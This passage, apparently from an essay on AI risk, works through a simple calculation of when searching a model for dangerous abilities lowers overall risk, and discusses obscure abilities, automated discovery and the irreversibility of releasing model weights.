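A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let $q$ be the chance that someone will discover and misuse a dangerous ability if the developer never looks for it. Let $r$ be the share of this risk that the developer could remove by finding the ability first, and $l$ the chance that the search itself leads to the same harm, through a leak or an accident. Without the search, the risk is $q$. With it, the risk is at most $q(1-r) + l$, so searching reduces the risk if

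$$l < qr$$

If $q$ is 20% and $r$ is 50%, the search is worthwhile if its chance of causing the harm is below 10%. If the ability is so obscure that $q$ is only 0.1%, and $r$ is still 50%, that limit falls to 0.05%. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and the calculation leaves out the search's cost and any other accidents it might cause.

This is awkward for novelty search, because the obscure abilities it is meant to find may be the ones that are safest left undiscovered. But $q$ will rise as more people use automated discovery, since other loops may find the same abilities. The value of $r$ depends partly on timing. Before release, a developer can retrain the model, add filters or decide not to release it. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't recall downloaded copies, and a later discovery may come too late to prevent much of the harm.
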